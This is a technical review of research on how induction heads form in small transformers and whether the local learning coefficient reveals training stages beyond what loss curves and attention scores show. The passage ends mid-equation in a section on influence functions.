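Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, separated these steps. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a small classification task. Each sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters, whose label the model must give. The labels are chosen at random for every sequence from a set of five, so the model can't solve the task by memorising which label belongs to which character.

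Early in training, the loss stays at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the model divides its probability evenly between the two labels in the sequence. The loss then drops abruptly to nearly zero as induction heads form.

Throughout training, a method called clamping replaces chosen activations with the ones a perfect circuit would produce, while the rest of the network trains as usual. If the clamped computation was delaying the circuit's formation, the delay should disappear.

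A toy model explains what to look for. Suppose that the circuit works only to the extent that three learned quantities multiply to the right value. Singh and colleagues use vectors, but single numbers are enough to see the effect. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc),$$

so $a$ hardly moves while $b$ and $c$ are small, and the same holds for each of the others. The table starts every unclamped number at 0.1 and fixes the clamped ones at 1.

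| Clamped | Initial rate of change of $a$ | Time until the free numbers reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.01 | 9.5 |
| $c$ | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.90 | 2.2 |

With nothing clamped, the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38 in the first 8.1 units of time and then to 0.04 in the next 1.4. This is a plateau followed by a sudden drop, although every quantity changes smoothly. When both $b$ and $c$ are clamped, the plateau disappears and the loss decays exponentially. Exponential decay under clamping therefore suggests that only one piece is left to learn.

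For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues kept a single second-layer head and tried several combinations.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| attention to the previous token | copying it, matching, output | much the same phase change |
| all of the first layer's work | matching, output | a sharper change, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
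| first layer and matching | output | smooth and exponential |
| output | first layer, matching | short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| first layer and output | matching | close to exponential |

In the output step, the induction head copies the label it attends to into the model's prediction. Earlier work had mostly treated this step as easy, but clamping showed that it is one of three interacting parts, along with the first layer's computation and the matching of queries to keys.

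Perfect attention to the previous token made little difference by itself. The curve changed substantially only when the researchers also supplied the copied token and kept it separate from the rest of the residual stream. Smeared keys provide roughly the same combination, which may be why they made the phase change happen earlier. So previous-token attention is part of the circuit, but its late formation does not explain the plateau in this model.

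In the same study, extra second-layer heads speed up the formation of the induction circuit, but the finished circuit doesn't need them. The full network has eight heads in its second layer, and several become induction heads. Removing any one of them from the trained model has almost no effect, except that removing the strongest lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. When the researchers trained the network with only one second-layer head switched on, each of the eight could learn the task, but later than the full network did. The first layer also has redundant heads. Three of its heads attend to the previous token, and each was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

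These models had to use the context, because nothing else could lower the loss below the plateau. On ordinary text, a model can lower its loss in many other ways, which could change how long the plateau lasts and which component ends it.

### Which part forms first

Clamping shows that the pieces depend on one another, but not the order in which they form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives that order mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The model's input is $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. The model has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of an item's vector.

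They proved that training explores very little of this space. Suppose that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. The weights then never leave a subspace of 19 dimensions, whatever the size of the model. Muşat and colleagues describe a position in this subspace with 19 pseudo-parameters, each of which scales a fixed pattern in the weight matrices. At the end of training three of them are large, and together they make an induction head:

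- $\alpha_3$ makes each label attend to the item before it, which is the previous-token step;
- $\beta_2$ makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item;
- $\gamma_3$ sends the retrieved label to the output.

The researchers then trained the model without the other 16 pseudo-parameters. The loss curve was very similar, and the induction head formed slightly sooner. In this model, nothing outside the circuit's three parameters helped the induction head form.

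A simpler solution could still help, because one such solution uses $\gamma_3$, which the researchers kept when they removed 16 other parameters. Before either layer has learned anything, attention is spread evenly and the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. That average contains the right label, so increasing $\gamma_3$ lowers the loss a little even without an induction head.

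It also determines the order. Under further assumptions, including that only the three parameters can change and that the final item always repeats the last one in the list, Muşat and colleagues proved that $\gamma_3$ reaches one half first, then $\beta_2$, then $\alpha_3$. When $N$ is large, the time to reach one half is proportional to $N$ for $\gamma_3$ and to $N^2$ for each of the other two. Once the output step works, the second layer can improve, because even an untrained first layer gives each label a faint trace of its own item. The first layer receives a strong gradient only when matching and output both work, and previous-token attention then forms quickly.

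Previous-token attention forms last in the simplified model, whereas in the two-layer language model previous-token heads form before induction heads. The difference between the tasks may explain this. The simplified model is scored on a single prediction, which previous-token attention doesn't improve without the rest of the circuit. In natural text, a head that attends to the previous token can also help predict common three-token sequences, so it may form independently of the induction circuit.

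The difference could also come from the measurements. An induction head can only attend to the right place if the first layer has already supplied the preceding token. If the second layer learned its matching weights early, as in the simplified model, its prefix-matching score would still stay low until the first layer supplied that token, and the previous-token head would seem to come first, or at least no later. Attention scores can show when the circuit starts to work, but they are poor evidence about which weights were learned first.

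### Simple solutions that help or delay

Models often find a crude way of using the context before they find induction, and Muşat and colleagues' averaging solution is one example. Two studies tested whether the crude solution affects what follows and reached opposite conclusions.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, used a two-layer attention-only network followed by a small feed-forward classifier. Each sequence contains eight items with their labels, drawn from 32 possible labels. Accuracy rises slowly before the abrupt change, as the network learns to choose a label from the context but not yet to pick the correct one. Guessing among eight labels instead of 32 raises accuracy from about 3 per cent to about 12 per cent. Attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label both appear only at the abrupt change.

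Reddy tested two features of the slow phase separately. The first was the final item's tendency to attend to labels in general. When he removed it from a minimal version of the network, the abrupt change still happened in the same way, so this tendency comes before the change but isn't needed for it in that network. The second was the strategy of naming a label from the context. To remove its benefit, he used only eight labels and put all of them in every sequence, so that naming a label from the context was no better than guessing. Only two of six random seeds then reached the induction solution, and the other four converged slowly to a worse one.

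His explanation uses a loss with three nested parameters. Let $\beta$ be the strength of previous-token attention, $\alpha$ the strength of matching in the second layer, and $\xi$ the degree to which the classifier's output vectors line up with the labels. For $N$ pairs and $M$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\ell = \ln\!\Big(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\Big),$$

$$z = \frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta+N}.$$

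If all three parameters start at zero, changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$ alone has no effect, because both act only through terms multiplied by $\xi$. The slope with respect to $\xi$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \xi} = -\frac{M-N}{M(2N+1)},$$

which is −0.044 for 32 labels and eight pairs. When $M = N$ it is zero, and training starts on a saddle point, from which small random differences lead to the induction solution or to the worse one. With spare labels, $\xi$ rises slowly until the slope for the other two parameters becomes steep. Output therefore comes first, as in Muşat and colleagues' proof. Reddy notes that large language models may not need the slow phase if they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, because this could line up the output from the start.

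Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a simple solution that gets in the way. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Every sequence comes from a new chain with two or three states, so the model has to estimate the chain's probabilities from the sequence itself. The best estimate of the probability that state $i$ leads to state $j$ is essentially

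$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ counts how often $j$ has followed $i$ so far, $N_i$ is the total number of observed transitions from $i$, and $k$ is the number of states. If the current state of a two-state chain has occurred eight times and the other state followed on six of them, the estimate is 7/10. An induction head that spreads its attention over all earlier matches can compute this, and Edelman and colleagues call it a statistical induction head.

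The model first gave every state equal probability, then predicted from how often each state had occurred in the sequence (unigrams). After a long plateau, it switched rapidly to the pair counts above (bigrams). A one-layer model never made this last switch. On sequences where the next state depends on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer went through similar stages, using single states, then pairs, then triples.

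To test whether the unigram stage helps, the researchers altered the training chains so that counting single states predicted no better than a uniform guess. Transformers trained on these chains learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that the unigram solution, which forms first, delays the induction head.

In a simplified model studied by Edelman and colleagues, the second layer clearly learns before the first. The model reduces the second layer to one matrix for matching states and the first layer to a list of weights, one for each distance it can look back. After one step of gradient descent, the matching matrix leans towards the correct answer, but the first layer's weights mostly favour the current token. Combined with an untrained matching matrix, those weights would amount to counting single states. The weight for looking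 one token back becomes the largest only at the second step. Edelman and colleagues say the evidence for the same order in the full transformer is less clear.

The calculation also predicts that the weights for looking back three or five tokens should grow along with the weight for looking back one, even though looking back three or five tokens is useless. The trained transformer showed the same pattern shortly before its second drop in loss, which is some evidence that the reduced model captures what the real one does.

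The two results are compatible if a simple solution's effect on the induction head depends on which component it trains. Naming any label from the context would help because it trains the output step, which the induction head needs. Counting states would delay the induction head because it pushes the first layer towards the current token, while the induction head needs that layer to look one token back. Neither study tested this explanation.

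### Two meanings of "bigram"

The bigram stage in Edelman and colleagues' Markov-chain task differs from the bigram stage of the language model, LM1. In the Markov-chain task, the bigram solution is the induction head, which counts pairs within the current sequence. In its bigram stage, LM1 learns which tokens follow which across the training corpus and stores this in its weights.

The synthetic studies show that an induction head can form without corpus bigrams, which are therefore neither part of the circuit nor generally required for its formation. Edelman and colleagues draw a new chain for every sequence, and Singh and colleagues assign labels at random, so no fixed table of pairs would predict the answer. Muşat and colleagues go further and make every item, label and position a fresh random vector. Induction heads formed in all three studies.

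Learning common pairs could still affect when an induction head forms in natural text. A model that hasn't learned these pairs gains a lot from learning them, which might outweigh the smaller gradient towards induction. Or learning pairs might prepare the embeddings that a matching head uses. None of these experiments separates the two possibilities, and the order LM1, LM2, LM3, LM4 is compatible with both.

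### Previous-state attention without an induction head

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a setting in which previous-token attention does not always lead to induction, so a rise in the previous-token score is not a reliable early sign of it. They also trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, this time with MLPs and ten states, but they drew all training sequences from a fixed set of $K$ chains. A model can therefore do well either by estimating probabilities from the sequence, which works for any chain, or by memorising the $K$ chains and using the sequence only to recognise which one generated it.

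Training was tracked with order parameters, a term from physics for numbers that distinguish one phase from another. The previous-state parameter measures how much the first layer attends to the state just before the current one. The induction parameter measures whether the second layer attends selectively to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

| Strategy | Previous-state parameter | Induction parameter |
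|---|---|---|
| Estimate from counts of single states | low | low |
| Recognise a memorised chain from single states | low | low |
| Recognise a memorised chain from pairs of states | high | low |
| Estimate from counts of pairs | high | high |

With many chains, the model moved abruptly from the top row to the bottom one, and the time this took did not depend on $K$ once $K$ was above a threshold. With few chains, it moved to memorising and gradually came to use pairs. Its first layer then attended to the previous state, as it would for an induction head, but the second layer pooled information from across the sequence to identify the chain. Both circuits use the previous-state step, so seeing it form does not tell an observer which circuit will follow.

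At intermediate values of $K$, the model formed an induction head only temporarily, then drifted into memorising pairs, a solution with a low induction parameter. The outcome depended on how varied the data were, which designers can change without changing the model's architecture.

### Repetition in the data

Singh and colleagues similarly found that the data affected timing. The matching step took longer to learn with more characters, and the output step took longer with more labels. Either change delayed the induction head. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they didn't test this.

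Aoyama and colleagues studied how much repetition in the training data is enough for induction heads to form, using a setting closer to ordinary language modelling. They measured the frequency of repetition, which is the share of tokens at which some token A occurs again after an earlier A B, and its reliability, which is the probability that B then follows again. They generated training text from the bigram statistics of a web corpus, set the frequency and reliability in the second half of each sequence, and trained a two-layer GPT-2 model for each of 60 combinations.

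The results showed a clear boundary. Below a certain combination of frequency and reliability, no induction heads formed. The fitted boundary, at which the best head should reach a prefix-matching score of one half, is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

| Frequency of a repeated A | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

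Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped. Both settings have the same number of completed repetitions, since the product is 0.09 either way, but in the second, predicting B after a repeated A would be wrong nine times out of ten. Induction heads form when copying is usually right, and frequent opportunities to copy do not seem to be enough.

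Aoyama and colleagues also generated text from synthetic processes and varied three properties: whether a token affects the next one, whether tokens fall into categories with similar behaviour, and how uneven the token frequencies are. No single property was enough to produce induction heads. With both frequency and reliability at 0.1, no process produced them. Categories and uneven frequencies mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, for example, only the process with categories, dependence between neighbouring tokens and Zipfian frequencies produced induction heads. Zipfian frequencies, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, are typical of natural language.

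When the underlying process made every token independent of the one before, induction heads failed to form even with frequency and reliability at 0.9. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing corpus bigrams, and it might suggest that induction depends on them. The result holds for the prefix-matching score, but it is less secure than the other results because some other measures showed partly induction-like behaviour in the same models.

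Context length has opposite effects in two of these studies. In Muşat and colleagues' model, doubling the number of pairs in the context roughly quadruples the time before an induction head forms. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula for natural text, doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by about 35 per cent. Aoyama and colleagues discuss the same conflict with a study of associative recall by Zucchet and colleagues (2025), in which longer contexts also delayed learning. They propose that a longer context gives the model more tokens per update, contains more repeated pairs, and adds distractors that make the right token harder to find. The first two effects dominate when a model predicts every token of natural text. Only the third applies when a model makes one prediction per sequence and always has exactly one matching item to find.

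### Which senses hold in which models

The table sorts the candidates. Corpus statistics and crude uses of the context have separate rows because the experiments treat them differently.

| Candidate | Part of the circuit? | Cause of its formation? | Earlier date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attention layer | yes in standard models, but smeared keys can replace it | makes formation possible | present from the start |
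| Previous-token attention | yes | little effect when supplied alone; the whole first-layer step speeds formation | first in the language model, last in the simplified one |
| Positional information | yes, for a first-layer previous-token head | not tested separately | available from the start |
| Corpus bigrams and n-grams | no | not required in synthetic tasks; open for natural text | yes, in the language model |
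| Crude use of the context | no, but it can train a part | helps in one task, delays in another | yes |
| Reliable repetition | no | yes | a property of the data |

The claims about which parts an induction head needs have the widest support, since they rest largely on what attention can compute. For example, a first-layer head needs positional information to single out the token immediately before. Without it, two occurrences of the same token get the same attention score, however far back they are, and the first layer of a two-layer model has no earlier layer to supply the position. Deeper models have more ways to get this information, and models with MLPs can use the same previous-token step for other purposes, as Gibson and colleagues' memorising models did.

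The strongest causal evidence comes from the artificial tasks, where researchers can clamp a step or delete a shortcut and train again. This evidence applies to networks with one or a few heads per layer that can solve their task only through the context. Two causal results come from models trained on ordinary text or imitations of it. Smeared keys make in-context learning appear earlier in training, and models form no induction heads when their training text lacks enough reliable repetition. Both are consistent with the clamping results, but they do not show which piece of the circuit a language model learns last.

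The timing of each part's formation is the finding least likely to carry over to other models. Previous-token attention forms before the induction head in one model and after the matching step in another, though part of the difference may be due to what the scores can detect. The order in which previous-token heads form during LM3 and induction heads during LM4 is therefore a finding about that kind of model trained on that kind of text. The previous-token heads are part of the later circuit in any case, but checkpoints from an undisturbed training run can't show whether their formation in LM3 causes LM4 to start.

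## What the learning coefficient adds to loss curves and attention patterns

Researchers can follow the formation of an induction circuit with loss curves and attention scores alone, as Olsson and colleagues did in 2022. Estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) takes more compute. Hoogland and colleagues trained their two-layer language model in about six hours on one GPU, but needed about 200 GPU hours to estimate its LLC across all checkpoints. For their later runs they used fewer chains, which brought the compute for estimation close to that for training.

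The case for the LLC rests on four claims: it reveals changes without requiring knowledge of the circuit, some of these changes are not visible in the loss curve, it carries information that the loss does not, and changes in degeneracy drive the formation of structures such as induction heads.

### How the stages got their names

The language model trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 100 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, for a total of about 5 billion tokens. The learning rate stayed constant throughout, which removes one doubt about the earlier results, because Olsson and colleagues' window overlapped or came close to changes in their learning rate and weight decay. The LLC curve divides the run into five stages, and Hoogland and colleagues used other measurements to work out what happened in each.

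| Stage | Steps | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | bigram score | reaches its lowest value at the end of the stage |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | loss without positional embedding; n-gram score | position starts to matter; sequences of three and four tokens improve |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token score | rises in two first-layer heads, and goes on rising in LM4 |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | prefix-matching score; in-context learning score | two second-layer heads become induction heads; the model gains more from context |
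| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | all of these | no significant change |

LM4 runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, overlapping the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported for their small models.

The bigram score is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the frequencies with which one token follows another in the training data. It can't fall below the entropy of those frequencies, and at the end of LM1 it was only 0.3 nats above that floor. The n-gram score compares two losses at the same position in a text,

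$$\text{n-gram score} = \frac{\text{loss on the } n\text{th token of ordinary text}}{\text{loss on the last token of common } n\text{-token sequences}},$$

so a score of 2 means that the loss on common sequences is half as large. Dividing by the loss on ordinary text separates the learning of particular sequences from a general improvement in using context.

### Detecting a change without knowing the circuit

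Hoogland and colleagues call the LLC an "unsupervised" alternative to progress measures that researchers design after reverse-engineering a mechanism. The claim is correct in the sense that they placed the stage boundaries without using any information about attention heads.

Naming the stages relied on earlier work. The previous-token and prefix-matching scores exist because Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues had already worked out the induction circuit, and Hoogland and colleagues chose the two-layer attention-only design so that they could compare their results with that work. Hoogland and colleagues say that a change revealed by the LLC still has to be interpreted.

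This can be hard when no mechanism is known, as in LM5. The estimated LLC rose during that stage, but none of the tests found a significant change. That could mean nothing important happened, or that the tests measured the wrong things. Wang and colleagues later found that the model's heads kept specialising during LM5, which supports the second explanation.

Separating detection from interpretation answers much of the objection. The LLC curve narrows the search from 5,000 saved checkpoints to a few intervals. The interval boundaries and the head scores come from separate measurements, so they might not have lined up. Comparing them is therefore a real test, but a weak one, because the scores change over thousands of steps and the boundaries depend partly on the smoothing and the tolerance.

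Unlike the prefix-matching score, the LLC can be computed without knowing the circuit in advance. The loss curve and the in-context learning score can too, and they take less compute, so the LLC is preferable only if it reveals something they don't.

### Changes that the loss curve hides

The boundary between LM3 and LM4 is the clearest example in the language model. The test loss fell by 0.18 nats over the 2,000 steps of LM3 and by 0.40 nats over the 8,500 steps of LM4. Measured against the logarithm of the training step, which is how Hoogland and colleagues measure the slope of the LLC curve, the average rates are close:

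$$\frac{0.18}{\ln(8{,}500/6{,}500)} = 0.67, \qquad \frac{0.40}{\ln(17{,}000/8{,}500)} = 0.58 .$$

These rates give little reason to place a boundary at 8,500 steps, but the estimated LLC has a local minimum there. It fell by 1.57 during LM3 and rose by 8.62 during LM4.

Attention scores also give some sign of this boundary, because the prefix-matching scores of the two induction heads start to rise only in LM4. But they don't show that many other heads were changing during LM3. The falling LLC was a reason to ask what else was changing, and Wang and colleagues' estimates for single heads later suggested that the multigram heads were being reorganised.

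However, the dip is small. With a multiplier $n\beta$ of 21.7, a fall of 1.57 corresponds to 0.07 nats of average excess loss. For their linear regression model, Hoogland and colleagues report that estimates made with different sampler seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, which is 0.06 nats at that model's multiplier of 66.7. If the language model's estimates are about as noisy in nats, a dip of this size in a single run could be chance. Chance seems less likely because the sampler used the same batches and noise at every checkpoint, and because the stage appeared in all five of Hoogland and colleagues' runs, though not in all of Wang and colleagues'.

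The regression model is a stronger example. It sees up to eight input–output pairs from a random linear function and has to predict the output for each new input. During stages LR3 and LR4, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, its performance on typical sequences kept improving while the estimated LLC fell strikingly. Hoogland and colleagues found two other changes in the same period:

- The model became worse at in-context learning when the inputs were much larger than usual. The loss curve could hardly show this, because such inputs are extremely rare in the training distribution.
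- Many of the weights in the final layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the output, shrank to zero. The model then read its prediction from a handful of the stream's dimensions.

Neither the loss nor an attention score would have led a researcher to look at the layer normalisation weights. The loss curve does clearly show two of this model's four stage boundaries, including the start of LR3, so the LLC's advantage is in detecting the later boundaries and showing the direction of the change.

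Some changes don't show up in the LLC curve either. The second-layer heads that later become induction heads begin K-composing with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns change. The LLC curve has no boundary for the later stages of this process. It also has no boundary to mark that the two induction heads form at different times, as Wang and colleagues found. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes to be large enough to produce plateaus.

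The tokeniser may also affect how visible a plateau is. Hoogland and colleagues think their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the plateau after LM1 more prominent, because a larger vocabulary would make each bigram much rarer.

### How much of the curve is the loss itself

The estimator multiplies a difference between two losses by a constant, so a fall in the model's own loss can raise the estimate even if nothing else changes. Let $L^*$ be the loss at the checkpoint and $\bar L$ the average loss of the weights that the sampler visits around it. Between two checkpoints,

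$$\Delta\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\Delta\bar L - \Delta L^*\big).$$

If the sampled loss $\bar L$ stays constant, each one-nat drop in the model's own loss adds 21.7 to the estimate. The next table compares this prediction with the changes Hoogland and colleagues published. They did not make this comparison.

| | LM3 | LM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in test loss | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Predicted change in the estimate if $\bar L$ is constant | +3.9 | +8.7 |
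| Observed change in the estimate | −1.57 | +8.62 |
| Implied change in $\bar L$ | −0.25 | less than 0.01 either way |

In LM4, the fall in the loss accounts for the entire rise in the LLC estimate. Because of rounding, the predicted value could be anywhere from 8.6 to 8.8, so the observed value fits as well as it could. Over the stage as a whole, the LLC rises in proportion to the fall in the loss. The rise that accompanies the induction heads is therefore poor evidence that the LLC tracks something separate from the loss.

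Still, we couldn't have predicted from the loss curve that the sampled loss would stay constant. If the loss surface around the model had moved down by 0.40 nats without changing shape, the sampled loss would have fallen by the same amount and the estimate would not have changed. Instead, the model's loss fell while the average loss of its noisy copies stayed the same.

The estimate may rise in LM4 because the model has formed an induction circuit that the sampler's noise easily breaks. Where the landscape is flat, the noise moves each weight by about 0.1, and an induction circuit needs several weight matrices in two layers to work together. Researchers could check this by measuring the prefix-matching scores of the sampled weights. Scores close to zero would indicate that the noise had removed the circuit.

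In LM3, by contrast, the model's loss fell by 0.18 nats while the sampled loss fell by 0.25, so the noisy copies improved more than the model did. The LLC therefore dipped, although a calculation from the loss curve alone gives a rise of 3.9. This dip is the evidence in these two stages that the LLC contains more information than the loss.

The calculation uses the test loss, which Hoogland and colleagues measured on 512 held-out texts, in place of the loss on the sampler's own batches. The two losses may not change by exactly the same amount, but a discrepancy of 0.01 nats would shift the prediction by only 0.2. A discrepancy would have to be 0.25 nats to account for the gap in LM3, which is more than the whole change in test loss over the stage. Repeating the calculation with the sampler's baseline loss at each checkpoint would remove the approximation.

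The sampler could have produced part of the dip in two ways, and this is harder to rule out.

Weight growth can lower the estimated LLC even when the model computes the same function. The sampler adds noise of the same absolute size to every weight, but layer normalisation makes a network partly insensitive to the overall scale of the weights that feed it, so the same noise disturbs the model less when those weights are larger. In a direction where the loss depends only on the weights' proportions, a 10 per cent increase in their size reduces the curvature by 17 per cent, and a gently curved direction then contributes up to 17 per cent less to the estimate. The exact LLC would not change. Hoogland and colleagues plot the total size of the weights beside the LLC curve, which allows a comparison of timing, but scaling the noise to the size of the weights would be a more direct control.

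A slope in the loss at the checkpoint also lowers the estimated learning coefficient. With the language model's settings, the estimate falls by 1.57 if the squared length of the gradient increases by a third of a unit. Hoogland and colleagues observe that the dip in the estimate comes before a bump in the loss. If the gradient grew as the model approached the bump, it would have lowered the estimate around the time of the dip. Measuring the gradient at each checkpoint would show how much of the dip this explains.

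Lau and colleagues found different learning coefficient estimates for image classifiers with the same training loss, but they compared finished models. Their result doesn't show that every rise or fall in the estimate during a single training run is meaningful.

### Does degeneracy drive the change?

The title of Hoogland and colleagues' paper has changed with its claim. The 2024 preprint was first called *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, and a later version was called *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The text is more cautious than the second title, as it describes its theoretical arguments as suggestive and leaves the search for a causal connection to future work.

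The LLC does not appear in the rule that updates the weights, so if degeneracy drives development, it must do so by making some paths through weight space more likely than others. Hoogland and colleagues' best argument comes from the regression model, where weights collapsed to zero although training included no weight decay or other explicit penalty on large weights. They suspect that training is biased towards degenerate solutions, in line with the free energy formula.

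They support this with a calculation for two linear maps applied in sequence. If the first map's output loses one dimension, the second map's weights for that dimension no longer have any effect. If the second map has 64 outputs, it has 64 such weights. Each had contributed one half to the LLC, so the LLC falls by 32. Similarly, once some layer normalisation weights are zero, the weights that follow them can vary in many ways without changing the network's output.

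Hoogland and colleagues list several reasons why this falls short of a causal account:

- The calculation assumes a complete collapse. In the real model, the weakest component of the token embedding still accounted for 2.9 per cent of the variance in the residual stream just after the embedding, and it is unclear how small a component must be before it no longer counts.
- The collapse may explain only part of the fall in the LLC.
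- The free energy formula doesn't explain why training reached the less degenerate solution first.

The causal order could also be the reverse. Forming a circuit changes a model's weights, and the LLC could change because the loss surface has a different shape around the new weights. Checkpoints can't separate the two possibilities, because each estimate describes only the weights at that moment. A more informative experiment would change a network's degeneracy while keeping its loss and data the same, then measure whether induction heads form earlier or later. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments have this structure, but they intervene on parts of the circuit instead of on its degeneracy.

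Hoogland and colleagues also take inspiration from nonlinear dynamics, the mathematical study of systems that change over time, where degeneracy does have a causal role. A system resting in a minimum can move abruptly to a different state when that minimum becomes degenerate and disappears. They acknowledge that bifurcation theory, which deals with such changes, concentrates on degeneracy at the boundary between stages, whereas they study how degeneracy changes during a stage. A rise in the LLC throughout LM4 therefore does not directly test bifurcation theory.

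### A dip without induction heads

A one-layer model is the hardest case to explain if the LLC's dip in LM3 is a sign of the induction circuit, because a one-layer model can't form that circuit. Hoogland and colleagues trained one on the same kind of text. By step 900, the same checkpoint as in the two-layer model, it had reached its best bigram score and begun to use positional information and improve on common n-grams. But its LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, so this checkpoint was its second stage boundary instead of its first.

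A standard one-layer model cannot form the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate the drop in its LLC, but they note that it resembles LM3, because in both models the LLC falls before a noticeable bump in the loss. The bump in the one-layer model comes much earlier than the induction bump. By step 900 the model had seen about 92 million tokens, and Olsson and colleagues' checkpoints for their small models were about 50 million tokens apart, so their curves could easily have missed something similar.

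The one-layer dip also limits Wang and colleagues' explanation for LM3, in which first-layer heads give up simple sequences to supply information to the second layer. A one-layer model has no second layer, so this can't explain its dip. Either the two dips have different causes, or they share a more general one, such as a model abandoning one way of predicting before it has fully learned a better one. The second possibility is attractive because it would also fit the bumps that follow, but the one-layer evidence is a single curve that nobody in the study examined in detail.

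Differences in the sampler settings complicate the comparison. Hoogland and colleagues used a step size of 0.003 and a localisation strength of 300 for the one-layer model, but 0.001 and 100 for the two-layer model. The LLC of the two-layer model rose throughout its first 900 steps. Estimating both curves with both sets of settings could show whether the early dip comes from the architecture or the sampler.

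The dip is therefore an unreliable indicator of induction heads. It occurred in a model that cannot form them in the standard way, and it was missing from some of Wang and colleagues' runs even though induction heads formed in all four.

### Curvature

The trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian are the obvious alternatives to the LLC, since they also describe the loss surface without requiring knowledge of the circuit. In the regression model, these curvature measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together early in LR2, but from about step 20,000 curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell in the first part of LR3, and at about step 120,000 curvature began to rise again while the LLC kept falling.

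Counting missed boundaries in this way treats the LLC's boundaries as correct. The fall in curvature from step 20,000 matches no LLC boundary, but it comes close to a real change in behaviour. At about 23,000 steps, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in its context but kept improving on the earlier ones. A researcher who started from the curvature could say that the LLC missed this change. The evidence shows that the two measures respond to different things, but it is too narrow to show that either is generally better.

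There is even less evidence for this comparison in the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues' test does not cover the language model, so it does not show whether the curvature of the whole network changes before, during or after the prefix-matching scores rise.

### The path of the model's outputs

Olsson and colleagues also plotted the token losses along their principal components and found a sharp turn in the training path. The first version of Hoogland and colleagues' paper used a related analysis of the model's outputs, called essential dynamics, alongside the LLC. The later version uses the LLC alone to place the boundaries between training stages.

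Such plots need careful reading, because a random walk in many dimensions also produces smooth, curved paths under principal component analysis. Over the length of the walk, the first component traces half a cosine wave and the second a full one. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which turns in the middle even though the walk's behavior doesn't change there.

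Hoogland and colleagues saw these curves when they analysed the language model's positional embeddings. At step 6,400, the first component explained 94.2 per cent of the variance, compared with the 61 per cent expected for a random walk, so they concluded that the embeddings lay roughly along a line. This arrangement would make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens.

The best reason to trust the turn that Olsson and colleagues found in the trajectory of per-token losses is that their one-layer model lacked it. The turn coincided with the rise in prefix-matching scores, so it could not be used to detect the change any earlier. Unlike estimating the LLC, analyzing per-token losses takes little compute beyond running the model on a fixed set of texts.

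### Influence between training examples

Another method asks how training on one token affects the loss on another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured this with the Bayesian influence function,

$$\text{influence}(i,j) = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j),$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the losses on two tokens and the covariance is over weights sampled near a checkpoint. A negative value means that giving more weight to one token in training would help the model to predict the other. The sampler is a variant of the one that estimates the LLC, and the formula closely resembles the susceptibilities of Baker and colleagues, with a second token's loss in place of a component's.

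The theory predicts a peak at a transition. Suppose that a Bayesian learner has probability $\pi$ of being in the old solution and $1-\pi$ of being in the new one. The covariance then contains an extra term,

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

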